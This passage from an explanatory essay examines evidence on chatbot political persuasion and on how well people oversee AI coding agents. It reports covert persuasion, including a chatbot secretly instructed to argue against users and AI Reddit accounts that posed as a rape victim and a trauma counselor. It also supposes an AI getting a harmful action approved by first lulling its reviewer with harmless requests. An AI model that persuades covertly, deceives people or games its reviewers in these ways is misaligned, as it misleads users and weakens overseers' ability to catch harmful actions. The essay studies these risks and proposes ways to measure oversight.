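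The table shows the average effect on everyone contacted if each person who engaged moved by 10 points. That assumption is generous for people who replied only once, since their reply might have been a request to stop.

| Method | What counts as engaging | Share who engaged | Average effect on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid Meta ad | At least one message | 0.4% | 0.04 points |
| Meta ad offering $1 | At least two messages | 0.9% | 0.09 points |
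| Wisconsin texts | Any reply | 0.9% | 0.09 points |
| Vector Political's texts | Ten or more texts | 0.5% to 2% | 0.05 to 0.2 points |

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video ads. This comparison strongly favors the chatbot because they assumed that a chatbot would keep all of its experimental effect in the real world, while an ad would keep only 1%. The 1% was the lowest guess from 12 experts they surveyed. The median guess was 14%, which would reduce the cost with ads to about $7 per voter.

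Chatbots have since become more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that newer models raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video. The models' effect was about 50% larger, but reach can vary much more than that. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average.

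Some voters use chatbots for election information without being recruited by a researcher. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults in October 2026, in which 8% said they were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who ask AI to help them choose a candidate. These people want an answer, so they may read it more carefully than a paid participant would. If a biased chatbot moved all of the 8% by 10 points, the average effect across all adults would be 0.8 points, which could decide a close election.

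However, political conversations are a small part of chatbot use. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* puts them at about half a percent of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, and only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion during everyday chatbot use. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. One version had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

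The other participants used an ordinary version for the same eight weeks. At the end, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, as in a typical persuasion experiment. This let the researchers compare forced and natural exposure in the same population.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.069), while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, hidden persuasion moved answers by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

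The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the biased chatbot had seen it mention basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and some suggested questions about money to everyone's version, but 40% of the people with the biased chatbot still never saw it mention basic income.

Low exposure explains only part of the difference. Having the biased version raised the share of people who saw at least one argument for its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the other people were unaffected,

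effect on those reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversations. Many people had also seen them days or weeks before the final survey, while the open conversation came right before the questions. A demand effect may also have increased the 0.36.

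Inattention may also have contributed, but the researchers cannot tell how much, because they recorded when the chatbot mentioned basic income but not whether the user read that part of the reply. Someone who wanted help with a budget might have taken the figures and ignored the rest. Asking people what the chatbot had said about basic income would have helped distinguish those who read the argument and rejected it from those who never noticed it.

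The study was also partly artificial. Participants chose what to talk about, but they earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. Paying them to use the chatbot probably increased their exposure. They had also consented to a study that might expose them to persuasive information, and this warning may have made them more skeptical.

Users of the biased version were slightly more likely to say it was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that argued more forcefully might therefore persuade more of its users but lose others.

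### People who didn't know they were in a study

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided the effects of payment and warnings by not telling people about their experiment. From late 2024 to early 2025, they used undisclosed AI accounts to comment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award the commenter a "delta", so the forum already had a measure of persuasion.

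The researchers reported that their AI accounts earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human commenters. The posters were not paid to read the comments, and a comment the poster ignored earned no delta, so the rate depended on both attention and persuasiveness.

The result is still weak evidence about voters in general, because people who post on the forum have asked for counterarguments, so their attention may not be typical even if it is natural. Some of the AI accounts also invented personal histories, with one claiming to be a rape victim and another a trauma counselor, so part of their success may have come from these false claims.

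The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. They said it had broken their rules on AI-generated comments and that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules and that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish the results.

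Velez and colleagues' experiment shows that researchers can preserve much of people's normal behavior without hiding the study from them. Participants consented and knew they might see persuasive information, but not what it would be about. This design is somewhat less realistic, since people who know they are in a study may be more alert than Reddit users who think they are talking to each other.

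### Approving what an AI agent does

Overseers are easier to observe than voters because software can record their decisions. Coding agents, which write and run programs, often ask for permission before changing a file or running a command. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests.

A 93% approval rate could mean that people approve requests without reading them, or that most requests are fine. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 70 would do damage. A perfect reviewer who rejects exactly those 70 and a careless reviewer who rejects 70 at random both approve 93% of requests, but the careless one stops only about five of the harmful ones.

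A better measure compares how people treat good and bad requests:

discrimination = share of bad requests rejected − share of good requests rejected

The perfect reviewer scores 100 points and the careless one scores about zero. To calculate these scores, researchers need to know which requests were bad, for example by having experts examine a random sample. The sample should include approved requests, since any problems the reviewer missed would be among them.

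Experienced users seem to supervise Claude Code differently from new ones. Anthropic reported that new users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it hundreds of times. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have stopped checking every step and started watching for signs of trouble. However, people who distrusted Claude Code may have stopped using it, which would leave a more trusting group of experienced users.

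An interruption is fairly good evidence that someone was watching at that moment. A lack of interruptions is harder to interpret, because the agent may have been doing well or the user may not have been watching.

Approval times are as ambiguous as reading times in a survey. Two seconds is enough to review a request to list the files in a folder, but not to read a 300-line change to a program. Some programmers also approve changes quickly because they plan to test the finished program later, and a record of permissions would not include that testing.

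### Errors that hardly ever happen

Even people who are trying to pay attention miss rare problems. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this for the British air force, whose radar operators had to watch for faint signals over long shifts. For two hours, volunteers watched a clock-like hand that occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They began to miss more of these jumps within the first half hour.

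People also miss more of what they are looking for simply because it is rare. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools, a simplified version of screening luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

If people who check AI behaved the same way, a more reliable AI would make its remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%:

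errors that get through before = 10% × 16% = 1.6%

errors that get through after = 1% × 30% = 0.3%

The AI makes a tenth as many errors as before, but the number that get past the reviewer falls only to about a fifth of what it was. The system is much safer than before, though less so than the AI's improvement alone would suggest.

These rates may not apply to reading code, which is very different from searching an image. People may also have missed some of the tools through slips in answering rather than failures to see them. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their previous answer. An undo button might help someone who approves a request too quickly, unless the agent has already sent an email or deleted the only copy of a file.

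Laboratory studies of oversight usually make AI errors common, because researchers need enough of them to measure. In the reading task used by Wen and colleagues, the AI was wrong about half the time. People who expect frequent mistakes have a good reason to look for them, so they might do worse with an AI that is right 99% of the time. An AI trying to get a harmful action approved could make this worse by waiting until its reviewer had approved a long series of harmless ones.

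Real threats are rare, so airport security services insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. A company could plant harmful requests among an agent's real ones and use software to block them even if the reviewer approves them. The share that reviewers reject would measure their attention much more directly than an approval rate, if the planted requests resembled real problems.

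Staff could agree to occasional tests in advance without knowing when they would happen, which avoids the Zurich team's failure to ask for consent. Knowing about the tests would probably make staff more careful, which would benefit a company that kept running them but make a researcher's results less representative of other workplaces.
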